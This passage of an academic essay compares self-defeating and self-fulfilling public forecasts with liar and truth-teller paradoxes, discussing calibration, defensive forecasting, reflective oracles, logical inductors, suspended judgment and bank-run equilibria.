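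These examples are strong evidence against a ban in a language meant for general use, but not every forecaster needs a type-free language. A weather service that publishes only probabilities of rain could use a typed one without losing anything. But if the service also publishes the probability that most of today's published probabilities are too high, that forecast is partly about itself. Such a ban would not help Alice either, because her boss makes her promotion depend on her credence, whatever language she uses to describe it.

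## Causal influence and self-reference by meaning compared

A public forecast that always turns out wrong looks like a liar paradox in real life, because both lead to an equation p = f(p) that has no solution. An argument from this resemblance to a shared structure needs three premises:

1. In both kinds of case, a probability p is acceptable only if p = f(p).
2. The shape of f determines whether the equation has no solution, one or several.
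3. Cases with the same equation and the same number of solutions share a structure.

If all three are true, a forecast with no self-consistent value has the structure of the liar, and a forecast with several has the structure of the truth-teller. We can call this the inheritance argument, since it implies that forecasts inherit their structure from the paradoxes.

*Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) comes close to making this comparison. It describes a predictor that must write 0 or 1 on a slip of paper at a set time to predict what a second system will do later. The second system sees the slip and always does the opposite. If P is the prediction and A the action, a correct prediction requires P = A, but the second system ensures that A = not-P. The predictor would therefore have to solve P = not-P. If the second system always obeyed the slip instead,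 the equation would be P = P, and either answer would be correct.

### Testing the premises

The number of solutions depends on which answers the forecaster may give, as well as on f. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, overlooks this when he argues that people can defy statistical predictions as easily as definite ones. In his example, someone hears that they will choose from a certain group of options r% of the time, and chooses from it (100 − r)% of the time instead. This defies the prediction for every r except 50. The reaction function is f(p) = 1 − p, so the equation p = f(p) has no solution if p must be 0 or 1, but has the solution 1/2 if p can be any probability. Someone could defy every prediction by using a rule with a jump, such as never choosing from the group if r is at least 50 and always choosing from it otherwise. With this correction, the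 second premise is true.

The equation in the first premise can mean different things. For a predictor, P = A is a task it can fail at. Rummens and Cuypers assume a deterministic universe, in which the initial conditions and the laws of nature already settle both P and A. Requiring P to equal A adds a third equation for the same two unknowns, and nothing guarantees that it holds. Suppose the predictor writes 0 whenever it can't find a solution. The second system then does 1, and the prediction is wrong. The predictor can know this in advance and still fail, because if it wrote 1, the system would do 0.

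When a forecast defeats itself, p ≠ f(p), which makes the forecast wrong but involves no contradiction. The plain liar sentence does lead to a contradiction, because a sentence is true exactly when things are as it describes. The liar must therefore have the same truth value as its claim that it is not true.

Dzhafarov, in a review of *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, imagines a demon trying to predict whether it will move or stay put in exactly an hour. The demon can defy any prediction it makes, and Dzhafarov considers the prediction a variant of the liar. But after the hour, the demon will have either moved or stayed put. Similarly, if two people give a contrarian opposite predictions about a yes-or-no choice, one of them will be right, whereas the liar can't consistently be called either "true" or "not true".

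The third premise is therefore too strong. An old-fashioned electric bell is a counterexample. When current flows, a magnet pulls the hammer and breaks the circuit. The current stops, the hammer springs back, and the circuit closes again. If 1 stands for a closed circuit and 0 for a broken one, neither value solves the bell's equation, p = 1 − p, so the bell has no steady state and keeps ringing. This is not a paradox. A forecast shares more than an equation with the liar paradox only if something turns a failed task into a contradiction, and whether anything does depends on what p stands for.

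### Reports, beliefs and meanings

In the simplest case, p is a number that someone announces. Suppose the school-closing rule is in force and a health agency announces a 0.8 probability of an epidemic. The schools close, and the probability falls to 0.1. If the agency knows the rule, it can privately believe 0.1 while announcing 0.8. Its beliefs can obey every axiom of probability, and it can know exactly what they are. The announcement is false, and perhaps dishonest, but the agency doesn't contradict itself by making it.

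A conflict appears if the agency also has to meet two demands. Let c be its private credence that there will be an epidemic.

- Public honesty requires the agency to announce what it believes, so p = c.
- Full knowledge requires it to know the reaction function and its own announcement, so c = f(p).

Together these two demands give p = f(p), which has no solution under the school-closing rule. An agency can easily meet one demand without the other. An honest agency that doesn't know the rule can believe 0.8 and announce it, though it will be mistaken. An agency that knows the rule can exaggerate to get the schools closed.

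When belief itself is the cause, its effect doesn't depend on whether the believer reports it honestly. In Hilary Greaves's original version of Alice's promotion, which Bowen quotes, Alice's insecure boss responds to her actual confidence, whatever she tells him. The chance that he promotes her is 1 − x, where x is her credence that he will, so a credence of 0.2 gives her a chance of 0.8. A credence of 0.5 matches the chance it produces, and Bowen suggests that it is the only rational one, provided that Alice knows both the setup and her own credence.

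A belief can therefore make itself less likely to be true without creating a paradox. The threshold version has no such solution, because the chance drops from 1 to 0 at one half, but it is paradoxical only if Alice knows the rule. If she does not know how her boss decides, she can have a credence of 0.8, fail to get the promotion and be no more irrational than anyone else who is disappointed.

The sentence π, the probabilistic liar, removes that escape as well, because its reaction function follows from arithmetic.

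| | What p is | Can the person believe something other than p? | Can the person be unaware of f? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public forecast | An announced number | Yes | Yes |
| Alice's promotion | Alice's credence | No | Yes |
| π | A person's credence in π | No | Only by doubting arithmetic |

### How Alice's promotion relates to π

Campbell-Moore considers the objection that Alice's story isn't really self-referential, and replies that Alice's promotion and π have the same form once everyone involved is certain of the boss's rule, certain that everyone else is certain of it, and so on. One can then ignore every possible world in which the rule fails. In the remaining worlds, π can stand for the claim that Alice gets the promotion.

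The philosophers Andy Egan and Adam Elga argued in 2005 that a rational person in Alice's position would never accept the rule. Accepting it would mean regarding herself as an anti-expert, someone whose considered opinions on a subject tend to be wrong. They argued that nobody can rationally do this while having coherent credences and knowing what those credences are. Campbell-Moore points out that this response is unavailable for π, because a person can't reject the equivalence without rejecting arithmetic. Logicians therefore need another treatment of π, which Campbell-Moore proposes could also let Alice accept the rule.

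Egan and Elga's response also requires more doubt about the rule than it may seem to. Suppose Alice knows her credence in the promotion is 0.6. If the rule holds, she won't be promoted, so all of that credence has to come from the possibility that the rule is false, and she must be at least 60% confident that it is. If her credence is 0.3 instead, the rule would guarantee her the promotion, so she can be at most 30% confident that the rule holds. Whatever her credence, she can't be more than 50% confident in the rule, which is hard to defend if she has watched her boss apply it for twenty years.

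The threshold version therefore produces the same conflict as π for someone who knows the rule and their own beliefs. The inheritance argument succeeds for this narrow class of cases because they satisfy the premises that produce the contradiction for π, as well as sharing its equation.

The resemblance also holds from an outside observer's point of view. Mahtani, in *Michael Caie's 'Calibration and Probabilism'*, discusses a sentence that is true exactly when one person, Annie, doesn't have a credence of at least one half in it. Mahtani explains that this sentence, unlike the liar, can be true without contradiction. If Annie's credence is 0.2, the sentence is true, and her friends can be certain of it. Mahtani compares such cases to what the philosopher Roy Sorensen calls epistemic blindspots, such as "S does not have any beliefs", which is consistent but which S can't truly believe.

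A forecaster facing a contrarian has a similar blindspot. Rummens and Cuypers contrast the predictor inside the universe with an imaginary observer outside it, who can work out both the prediction written on the slip of paper and the action that follows. In practice, a colleague who doesn't tell the contrarian their own forecast can do much the same. The liar paradox, by contrast, is just as much a problem for outsiders.

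### Time, noise and silence

A forecast comes before the event it concerns, but the equation p = f(p) leaves out this order in time. Rennick (2021), in a paper also called *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, gives the example of a fortune teller who tells a man that he will be wearing red shoes when he meets his true love. Because of the prediction, he wears red shoes every day from then on. The causation runs only from the prediction to the shoes, so this is an ordinary causal chain. It would be a loop only if the later event had also caused the prediction, as it might if the fortune teller could really see the future.

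*Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael 2019) examines a case closer to a loop. It is easy to build a box that flashes red when given the prediction "green", and green when given "red". The paper considers a predictor in a deterministic universe that knows enough about the past to work out the whole future, and has to feed its prediction to the box. Information about the future would then reach the box in time for the box to prevent that future.

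Ismael argues that no predictor within the universe can have this much information. Past events settle what happens next only if nothing else exists that could interfere, and a predictor can't establish that from any number of observed events. Without such a predictor, the box just falsifies the predictions it receives. Ismael also observes that one can describe the puzzle without mentioning prediction. The box would work the same way if nobody interpreted the words "red" and "green", whereas π would have no reaction function without its meaning.

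Delay helps Alice less than it helps a public forecaster. Suppose her boss judges her manner on Monday and announces his decision on Friday. On Monday she needs some credence about Friday, and if she knows the rule and her own mind, no credence is the right one to have. On Tuesday, if she remembers that her credence on Monday was 0.3, she can be certain, correctly, that she will be promoted. But a person can also safely evaluate a sentence about their own Monday credence if they wait until Tuesday, so the dates matter more than whether the link is causal or comes from meaning.

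Causal influence differs more clearly from self-reference by meaning in that it can be noisy. Alice's boss can't read her mind perfectly. Suppose that his impression of her credence is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that he promotes her if his impression is below one half. Her chance of promotion then falls smoothly as her credence rises, and it is exactly 0.5 when her credence is 0.5, so a self-consistent credence exists, as in Greaves's version. This remains true however small the noise is, but with less noise, her credence has to be closer to 0.5 to nearly match her chance. With a credence of 0.51, her chance is 0.46 if the standard deviation is 0.1, but only 0.16 if it is 0.01.

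Nothing similar happens to the sentence π, which is false if its probability is exactly one half. The closest counterpart is the slightly imprecise self-knowledge that Paul Christiano and colleagues allow, but this doesn't make π's threshold any less sharp.

A forecaster can't always rely on noise either, because readers can see a printed number exactly. Scriven uses an election to argue that even large groups can react with a jump. Suppose a candidate would get 54% of the vote without a forecast, but supporters making up 6% of voters will desert if a forecast shows the candidate winning, perhaps because they only wanted to register some support. A forecast above 50% then produces a vote of 48%, and any other forecast produces 54%, so every forecast is wrong. If only 3% would desert, a forecast of 51% would be correct. Scriven finds such a jump plausible because 50% is where a forecast switches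 from one winner to the other. Real voters may not all respond at that point, but unlike drivers choosing between two roads, they have a reason to.

A forecaster can also keep its forecast private. If the agency does this, the schools stay open, and it can correctly believe that the probability of an epidemic is 0.9. Rummens and Cuypers make this explicit by listing disclosure of the prediction as a separate condition of their paradox.

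Alice can't avoid the problem by having no opinion about whether she'll be promoted. Without an opinion, she doesn't have a credence of at least one half, so her boss will promote her. Once she notices this, she has an excellent reason to be confident that she'll be promoted, but if she becomes confident, she won't be. Anyone who tries to have no credence in a sentence like Annie's faces the same problem, because the sentence is then true and they can work out that it is.

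### Whether there has to be a contrarian

The diagonal lemma guarantees that sentences like π exist, but no theorem guarantees that every forecast will reach someone who acts to make it false. Scriven came closest to such a theorem by arguing that a suitably motivated person would be unpredictable even if the predictor kept the prediction secret.

Scriven's contrarian has at least two options and cares more about surprising the predictor than about getting the best option rather than the worst. The contrarian also knows all the information the predictor is using and has time to work out what it implies. If this information implied that the contrarian would choose a particular option, the contrarian would work that out and choose another, making the prediction false. Since accurate information can't imply anything false, Scriven concludes that it implies no prediction. The predictor can still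 guess, but can't have good grounds for confidence in the guess.

Scriven compares this to Gödel's proof that certain formal systems contain a true statement they can't prove. One can strengthen the system to prove that statement, but the stronger system will have a new one it can't prove. In the same way, learning more about a contrarian makes new predictions possible, but if the contrarian learns the same things, he can make new choices that nobody can predict.

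Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, point out that Scriven's argument tacitly assumes that the predictor and the contrarian can both finish their calculations. They see no reason to believe this. The predictor has to calculate what the contrarian will do, including the contrarian's own calculations, and the contrarian has to reproduce the predictor's calculations, so the amount of computing each needs depends on how much the other does. If only the predictor finishes, the prediction is correct because the contrarian never finds out what to defy. If only the contrarian finishes, the predictor has to guess.

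Lewis and Richardson accept that for any predictor, there could be a contrarian whom that predictor can't predict. They deny that Scriven has shown the stronger claim, that there could be one contrarian whom no predictor can predict. Giving the contrarian unlimited time doesn't establish the stronger claim, because a predictor with unlimited time could keep pace, and then neither might ever finish.

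Rummens and Cuypers avoid the race by fixing the time of the prediction and showing it to the contrarian, who then only has to read one symbol and do the opposite, as Ismael's box could. A single simple machine can therefore defeat any predictor, however powerful, that has to reveal its prediction to the machine. But this argument doesn't establish Scriven's claim about secret predictions, and it applies only where someone has built the machine and connected it to the forecast.

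The weaker claim that Lewis and Richardson accept has the same logical form as the diagonal lemma, which provides a troublesome sentence for each way of assigning probabilities in a suitable language. But that sentence already exists in the language, while the contrarian could exist but need not. Scriven notes that even a comet's return could become unpredictable if astronomers' forecasts led someone to intercept and destroy it. That would require someone who wanted to destroy the comet and could reach it.

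## When no single forecast is self-consistent

Statisticians and logicians have both proposed remedies for cases in which no forecast is self-consistent. To compare them, suppose that a health agency facing the prophet's dilemma announces the probability p of an outbreak every week. Officials prevent the outbreak exactly when p is at least one half, so the reaction function is

f(p) = 1 if p < 1/2, and f(p) = 0 if p ≥ 1/2.

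Alice's promotion and π, the probabilistic liar, have the same reaction function, f. No number satisfies f(p) = p, so every remedy gives something weaker than a single correct number.

### Accuracy on average

The least demanding standard is that forecasts match outcomes on average. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, in *Defensive Forecasting* (2005), describe a forecaster who can meet this standard against any opponent. The forecaster announces 1 if there have been more outbreaks than the sum of past forecasts, 0 if there have been fewer, and either number if they are equal. Under the officials' rule, the forecasts can run 0, 1, 0, 1 while the outcomes run 1, 0, 1, 0. Both average one half, although every forecast is as wrong as possible.

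Calibration is stricter because it applies to each forecast value separately. In 1985 the statisticians David Oakes and Philip Dawid showed that no deterministic method is calibrated for every sequence of outcomes. Dawid imagined an adversary who waits for each forecast and then follows the officials' rule. The event always happens after a forecast below one half and never after a higher one, so its frequency after any given forecast value differs from that value by at least one half.

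Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra published a way round this in 1998. Their forecaster chooses at random between neighbouring values. The adversary may know the odds but has to fix the outcome before the draw. Suppose the forecaster chooses between 0.49 and 0.51, and the adversary applies the threshold rule to the average forecast. In odd weeks the forecaster gives 0.49 a 51% chance, so the average is just under one half and the event happens. In even weeks the chance is 49%, so the average is just over one half and the event doesn't happen. In the long run, the event follows 51% of the 0.49 forecasts and 49% of the 0.51 forecasts, so both are right to within two percentage points. Foster and Vohra's full method uses the past record to set odds that work against every adversary.

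Officials who read a public forecast can wait until after the random draw to decide what to do. They know which number the agency announced, so an outbreak follows every forecast of 0.49 and no forecast of 0.51. Randomising helps the agency only if officials decide before the draw, or if the people checking its record group forecasts this close together.

### Defensive forecasting

Vovk, Takemura and Shafer avoid the problem by limiting how sharply a test can distinguish between forecasts. In their game, a sceptic bets against the forecaster. Before each forecast, the sceptic states a stake S(p) for every number p that the forecaster might announce. The sceptic then gains

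S(p) × (y − p),

where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If events are more frequent than the forecasts near 0.3, for example, a sceptic can make money with positive stakes near 0.3. The stake has to vary continuously with p. The forecaster can then use a simple strategy:

- If S(p) is zero for some p, announce that p. The sceptic gains nothing.
- If S(p) is always positive, announce 1. Since y − 1 is never positive, the sceptic can't gain.
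- If S(p) is always negative, announce 0. Since y is never negative, the sceptic again can't gain.

One of these cases always applies. This follows from the intermediate value theorem, which also guarantees a correct public forecast when the reaction is continuous. Here only the stakes have to be continuous, so the reaction can jump at any point.

In a practical version called K29, the stake at p is a weighted sum of past errors (outcome minus forecast), with more weight on errors from forecasts close to p. Under the officials' rule, K29 can start with a forecast of 1, which is too high by 1, followed by a forecast of 0, which is too low by 1. These errors balance at 0.5, which becomes the third forecast. Vovk and colleagues point out that with a fine enough range of tests, the forecasts approach 0.5. An outbreak still follows every forecast just below 0.5 and none at or just above it, but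 people who measure the forecasts with limited precision can't detect this. A sceptic who could stake 1 on every forecast below 0.5 and −1 on all others would win about half a unit a week.

*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, a 2025 survey, says this approach turns a contest with an adversary into "simple bookkeeping". The forecaster corrects past errors without knowing what causes outbreaks. This limits what calibration can prove, since a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated while ignoring useful information.

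### What Perdomo's guarantee covers

Perdomo's method for learning calibrated public forecasts uses algorithms of this kind. An algorithm that works against an adversary who sees every forecast also works when the public sees them. The forecaster runs the algorithm for n cases and saves the forecasting rule from each one. For each new case, the forecaster picks one of the n saved rules at random.

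The guarantee concerns a finite collection of tests. Each test c gives every combination of a case and a forecast a weight between −1 and 1, such as a high weight for smokers with forecasts near 0.3. With probability at least 1 − δ, every test satisfies

|average of c × (p − y)| ≤ R(n)/n + 4√((log N + log(1/δ))/n),

where N is the number of tests and R(n) is the largest total error that the algorithm allows over n rounds. If the tests vary continuously with the forecast, K29 keeps R(n)/n below √(N/n). With ten tests, 100,000 cases and δ = 0.05, the whole bound is about 0.04. If the only test gives every case a weight of 1, the guarantee covers just the overall average, which the forecaster who alternates between 0 and 1 also gets right.

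Perdomo's proof that such forecasts can be undesirable uses a reaction with a jump. The probability of the event is p + 0.01 if the forecast p is at most one half, and p − 0.01 if it is higher, so no single forecast is correct. A forecaster who chooses with equal probability between 0.5 and a very slightly higher number can pass every continuous test to any precision. But the expected squared error is then about 0.25, essentially the largest possible. Announcing 0 or 1 would make the outcome almost certain and reduce the error to 0.01.

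Under the officials' rule, by contrast, a forecast of 0.5 has the smallest squared error. Forecasts near 0.5 are therefore about the worst choice in Perdomo's example and about the best for the health agency, although they pass the same tests in both cases. Perdomo proves that forecasts calibrated on suitable tests are close to performatively stable, but they may be far from performatively optimal.

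### Uncertainty about one's own credence

The slightly imprecise self-knowledge that allows a credence of one half in π comes from Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, who worked out the approach at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls the result a "loophole" in Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently expressive language can't define truth for its own sentences. The approach replaces truth with probability and requires self-knowledge only in this form:

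If a < P(A) < b, then P(a < P(⌜A⌝) < b) = 1.

Under this principle, a person whose credence in A is strictly between a and b is certain that it lies in that range. If their credence in π is 0.6, they are certain that it is between 0.55 and 0.65. They are therefore certain that π is false, so their credence in π should be 0. A credence of 0.4 would make them certain that π is true. Only 1/2 avoids a contradiction, because they can then remain unsure whether their credence is at least 1/2. If the principle used ≤ instead of <, they would have to be certain that it was at least 1/2, which would restore the contradiction.

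Christiano and colleagues use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that credences like this exist for all sentences at once. The theorem extends Brouwer's from functions that return a single point to maps that return a set of points. It guarantees that some point belongs to the set that the map returns for it. In finite dimensions, the domain must be closed, bounded and convex, each returned set must be convex and non-empty, and the map's graph must include all its boundary points.

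The threshold rule f doesn't meet these conditions, because its graph rises to the edge of the point (1/2, 1) without including it. Adding that point isn't enough, since the set {0, 1} isn't convex. One has to fill in the whole jump:

F(p) = {1} if p < 1/2, [0, 1] if p = 1/2, and {0} if p > 1/2.

Now 1/2 belongs to F(1/2), so 1/2 is a fixed point. The weakened principle produces this map for π. If a person's credence in π is 0.6, what they know about that credence forces π to have probability 0. If it is 1/2, any probability from 0 to 1 is consistent with what they know. The full proof uses an infinite-dimensional version of the theorem because the language contains infinitely many sentences. The resulting credences obey the principle, but a person who was certain of the principle in general would again face a contradiction.

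Randomised forecasts fill the same jump. If the agency announces 0.49 with probability w and 0.51 otherwise, its average forecast is 0.51 − 0.02w and outbreaks occur in a share w of weeks. The two are equal when w = 0.5. As w goes from 0 to 1, the plot of outbreak frequency against average forecast is a steep line across the jump, and it approaches the vertical as the two forecasts get closer together. The mathematics is the same, but one half is now a frequency across many weeks that anyone can check, and no comparable record exists for a person's credence in π.

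### Random answers at the threshold

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) fills the jump with random answers. Its oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about computer programs, including programs that consult the oracle. When asked whether a program's probability of returning 1 is above p, the oracle must answer yes if it is higher and no if it is lower. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

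A program can ask the oracle whether the program's probability of returning 1 is above one half, then return 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, the program returns 1 with probability 1 − q. If 1 − q were above one half, the oracle would have to answer yes every time, so q would be 1 and the program would never return 1. If 1 − q were below one half, q would have to be 0 and the program would always return 1. The only consistent value is q = 1/2, because the oracle may answer at random when the program's probability of returning 1 is exactly one half. The proof that one oracle can handle every program also uses the infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem.

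The same device solves a problem in game theory. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. If each player could predict the other's definite choice, the loser would always want to switch. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that players who consult a reflective oracle play a Nash equilibrium, which in this game means each player chooses heads half the time.

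The officials could similarly help the health agency by tossing a coin whenever the forecast is exactly one half, which would make that forecast correct. But the agency can't adopt this remedy alone, because the officials would have to change how they react. The designers of a reflective oracle, by contrast, can choose how it answers.

### Prices that approach the threshold

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes a logical inductor, a program that assigns probabilities to logical sentences while it is still working out which ones it can prove. Its probabilities can be read as daily prices, set so that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

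For each day n, let χₙ be a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 0.5. If the price were 0.4 on infinitely many days, a trader could keep buying at 0.4 and eventually collect 1 each time. If it were 0.6, the trader could keep selling. The prices therefore converge on 0.5. Traders can't exploit the tiny differences that remain, because their orders must vary continuously with the price and so can't switch abruptly from buying to selling at 0.5.

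This is very close to defensive forecasting, with the traders as the sceptic. In both, the forecaster sets a price at which continuous bets can't make a reliable profit. Each χₙ concerns a particular day, just as each of the agency's forecasts concerns a particular week. Once the day has passed, the inductor can work out whether χₙ was true, and its price moves to 0 or 1. No later date settles π this way, because π refers to its own probability without specifying a day.

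### Suspended judgment and its revenge

A person can suspend judgment instead of giving a number. Bowen represents this attitude by a credal set that includes probabilities both below and above one half. The person has no opinion on whether the sentence is more likely than its negation, less likely, or equally likely. By contrast, someone with a credence of 0.5 considers the two equally likely.

For the probabilistic liar, Bowen proposes the whole range of probabilities from 0 to 1. A narrower range, such as 0.2 to 0.7, is enough for suspending judgment in other cases. If suspending judgment always required the whole range, a person who suspended judgment on ten unrelated claims would also have to suspend judgment on whether all ten were true. With a range of 0.2 to 0.7 for each claim, the probability that all ten are true is at most 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.03, so the person can reasonably doubt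 that all ten are true.

Bowen replies that Caie's argument assumes a single credence, from which a person can infer whether π is true. Bowen argues that a person who suspends judgment can't infer this, and suggests that π may then be neither true nor false. Thinking about their own attitude therefore gives them no reason to change it. Every member of the set still obeys the axioms of probability.

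A new sentence can create a problem for this solution. Let β be the sentence "You either suspend judgment on β or have a credence below one half in β." If you suspend judgment, β is true, so you should be confident of it. But if you are confident of it, β is false. Logicians call this a revenge paradox because it uses the terms of a proposed solution to construct a new paradox.

Bowen replies that it should be indeterminate which attitude you have to β, much as it can be indeterminate whether a colour patch between red and orange is red. Bowen represents this indeterminacy with a set of credal sets. You can be expected to know your determinate attitudes, but not to be certain which attitude you have when no fact settles it. A further sentence can refer to that indeterminacy, and Bowen responds by making it indeterminate which set of credal sets applies. This can continue forever, but Bowen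 argues that each step repeats the same response and requires no new kind of attitude.

The reply also depends on a weak logic of determinacy, in which something can be determinately true without it being determinate that it is determinately true. Otherwise the extra levels collapse and the paradox returns. Such a logic is plausible for colours, where the border between the clearly red and the borderline cases is itself unclear, but harder to accept for an ideally rational person's knowledge of their own attitudes.

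A public range doesn't have this problem. Suppose the agency announces only that the probability is somewhere from 0 to 1, and the officials act whenever the top of the range is at least one half. They act, no outbreak occurs, and the resulting probability of 0 lies within the range. This range will contain the result whatever rule the officials adopt for ranges, but it gives the public no information. The agency can also work out privately that there will be no outbreak. Although the public range resembles Bowen's set, it only has to contain the resulting probability, while Bowen's set describes an attitude that another sentence can mention.

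The set is also the same interval as F(1/2), from 0 to 1. Kakutani's theorem uses that interval to find a single number within it, whereas Bowen's answer is the whole interval.

### Revising without end

The agency could forecast 0 in the first week and then use the share of past weeks that had an outbreak. Under the officials' rule, its forecasts would be the values of π in revision theory when all earlier stages count: 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and so on. If the agency instead used last week's outcome, its forecasts would alternate between 0 and 1, as the revision sequence does when only the latest stage counts. In both cases, the calculations are identical at every finite stage.

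However, each forecast is about a different week, so the agency's long-run record can be good even though no individual forecast matches the probability it produces. By contrast, every stage of the revision sequence assigns a probability to the same sentence, and Campbell-Moore acknowledges that identifying any stage as the correct one is problematic.

The agency also never reaches anything like the limit stages of revision theory. If it stops after a thousand weeks, it can report that outbreaks followed about half of the forecasts it made near one half, whereas a logician who stops after a thousand stages has a value that the next stage would change.

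## When several forecasts would each come true

A health agency facing the prophet's dilemma has no correct number to announce. The newspaper in the bank-run example by Oesterheld and colleagues has three to choose from. Its reaction function is

f(p) = p − 3(p − 1/10)(p − 3/5)(p − 9/10)/2.

The three self-consistent forecasts, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, are not equally easy to reach, and 0.6 is very hard to keep.

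### Where repeated forecasts end up

Suppose the newspaper doesn't know f. It covers many similar banks, and each month it publishes one probability for all of them, sees what share suffer a run, and publishes that share the next month. As with the health agency's corrections, the slope of the curve at a self-consistent forecast determines whether small errors grow or shrink. The slope is

1 − 1.5 × [(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9) + (p − 0.1)(p − 0.9) + (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)].

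At p = 0.1, the last two products are zero and the first is (−0.5)(−0.8) = 0.4, so the slope is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The same calculation gives a slope of 1.225 at 0.6 and 0.64 at 0.9. A small error therefore shrinks by 60% a month near 0.1 and by 36% near 0.9, but grows by 22.5% near 0.6.

| Month | Starting below 0.6 | Starting above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.650 |
| 5 | 0.482 | 0.703 |
| 9 | 0.330 | 0.785 |
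| 13 | 0.141 | 0.860 |
| 17 | 0.101 | 0.892 |

Any first forecast below 0.6 eventually leads to 0.1, and any first forecast above it leads to 0.9.

Smaller corrections ended the health agency's cycle because its announcements had been overshooting the correct value. The newspaper's forecasts instead drift steadily away from 0.6, and moving only part of the way each month just slows the drift. A newspaper that knows f can publish exactly 0.6 and be right. If it publishes 0.601 and then follows the results, its forecast will still be about 0.608 ten months later, so it can look settled for months before it moves noticeably away from 0.6.

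### Leap and the truth-teller

The bank case, like the truth-teller, has several consistent answers, and nothing in the question favors one over the others. Bowen remarks that any truth value we give the truth-teller is likely to seem unprincipled. If an editor considered only accuracy, choosing to print 0.1 rather than 0.9 would also seem unprincipled.

A closer match is Leap, a case that Bowen adapts from Hilary Greaves and the philosopher William James. A man stuck in the Alps can escape only by jumping across a chasm. If he is confident, he takes a proper run-up, and if he isn't, he may stumble. His chance of success equals his credence that he will succeed, so f(x) = x and Leap is a probabilistic truth-teller. Bowen sets out three answers to the question of what he should believe:

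- Any credence is rational, because each one matches the chance it produces.
- Only 0 and 1 are rational, because only then does his credence match what actually happens.
- Only 1 is rational, because no other credence guarantees that he gets across.

The first answer compares his credence with the chance of success, and the second compares it with the outcome. With a credence of x, his expected Brier penalty is x(1 − x), which is 0.25 at one half and zero only at 0 and 1. Neither standard favours 1 over 0, since his belief would also be accurate if he were certain that he would fall and then fell. The third answer therefore needs a reason besides accuracy, presumably that he would rather live, which is a good reason to want to be confident but isn't evidence that he will succeed.

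### What selects an outcome in the world

The analogy with the truth-teller weakens when we ask which value will come about. The newspaper's first forecast is a fact about the past, and together with the curve it determines where the later forecasts go. In revision theory, the starting value similarly determines whether the probability of η, the sentence that is true exactly when its own probability is at least one half, goes to 0 or to 1. But a logician chooses that starting value, and another logician can choose differently without getting any fact about η wrong.

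People can also change the bank's curve. Suppose a partial deposit guarantee lowers the probability of a run by three percentage points at every published forecast. The curve then no longer meets the diagonal near 0.6 or 0.9, and the only self-consistent forecast is about 0.06. If the newspaper has been publishing 0.9, its forecasts will fall month by month towards 0.06, so the three-point reduction will eventually lower the probability of a run by more than eighty points.

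Leap looks more like the truth-teller because its slope is exactly 1 everywhere. Errors neither grow nor shrink, so the man keeps whatever credence he starts with. But a small change to the curve can leave only one self-consistent credence. If the most confident jumpers sometimes slip and the least confident sometimes get lucky, so that f(x) = 0.05 + 0.9x, that credence is 0.5. The bank example is less sensitive. If its curve moves up or down by two percentage points, there are still three self-consistent forecasts, with slightly different values.

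Kripke's construction avoids an arbitrary starting point by assigning no truth values at first, and the truth-teller still has none at the least fixed point. One can treat the bank similarly by starting with the whole range from 0 to 1 and repeatedly applying f to both ends. The range narrows to 0.081–0.946, then to 0.093–0.926, and approaches 0.1–0.9. A newspaper could publish that range, but its readers would then react to it. The truth-teller can remain undecided, but each bank will either suffer a run or not, so something besides the curve has to settle which forecast people act on.

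An event could be as undetermined as the truth-teller only if someone really knew the future. In an example from Rennick, Joakim puts on a black kimono because an oracle told him that he would wear it, and the oracle knew this because he wears it. Each event has a cause, but Rennick quotes the philosopher David Lewis's remark that such a loop as a whole may have no explanation. The story would be just as consistent if the kimono were white. The newspaper can't see the future, so its forecast has earlier causes.

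### How economists choose between a run and calm

In 1983 the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published a model of a bank whose investments earn a profit only if it holds them for a long time. If the bank ends them early, it only gets its money back, but it has promised more than that to depositors who withdraw early, so it can't pay everyone at once. If depositors expect each other to wait, waiting is best because it earns more. If they expect each other to withdraw, it is best to withdraw before the money runs out. Either expectation would come true if depositors shared it. Diamond and Dybvig didn't derive which one would prevail, but suggested that it could depend on anything everyone observes, such as a gloomy government forecast or even sunspots. In their model, deposit insurance prevents a run by making it safe to wait whatever the other depositors do.

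Later economists looked for a reason one outcome would prevail. Their best-known method, the theory of global games, comes from a 1993 paper by Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme. The method drops the assumption that everyone knows exactly how strong the bank is. Suppose the bank survives if the share of depositors who withdraw is no greater than its strength, s. A depositor who stays ends up 10 dollars better off than one who withdraws if the bank survives, and 30 dollars worse off if it fails. If everyone knows that s is 0.5, a forecast of calm would come true if everyone believed it, and so would a forecast of a run.

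Now give each depositor a private, slightly inaccurate estimate of s, and suppose that depositors withdraw if their estimate is below some cut-off. A depositor whose estimate is exactly at the cut-off doesn't know how it ranks among the others, so every share of withdrawals from 0 to 100% seems equally likely. The bank therefore seems to have a probability of about s of surviving, and staying breaks even when

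10s = 30(1 − s),

which gives s = 0.75. Banks weaker than this fail and stronger ones survive.

This result depends on private information. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin, who applied global games to currency crises, found that several outcomes can become self-consistent again if public information is precise enough compared with private estimates. A trusted newspaper's forecast is such public information, because each depositor knows that the others have seen it too. The theory is therefore least able to narrow the self-consistent forecasts to one when the forecaster is influential. It doesn't help with the truth-teller, because there is no hidden strength for anyone to estimate.

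### Predictors that pick among true forecasts

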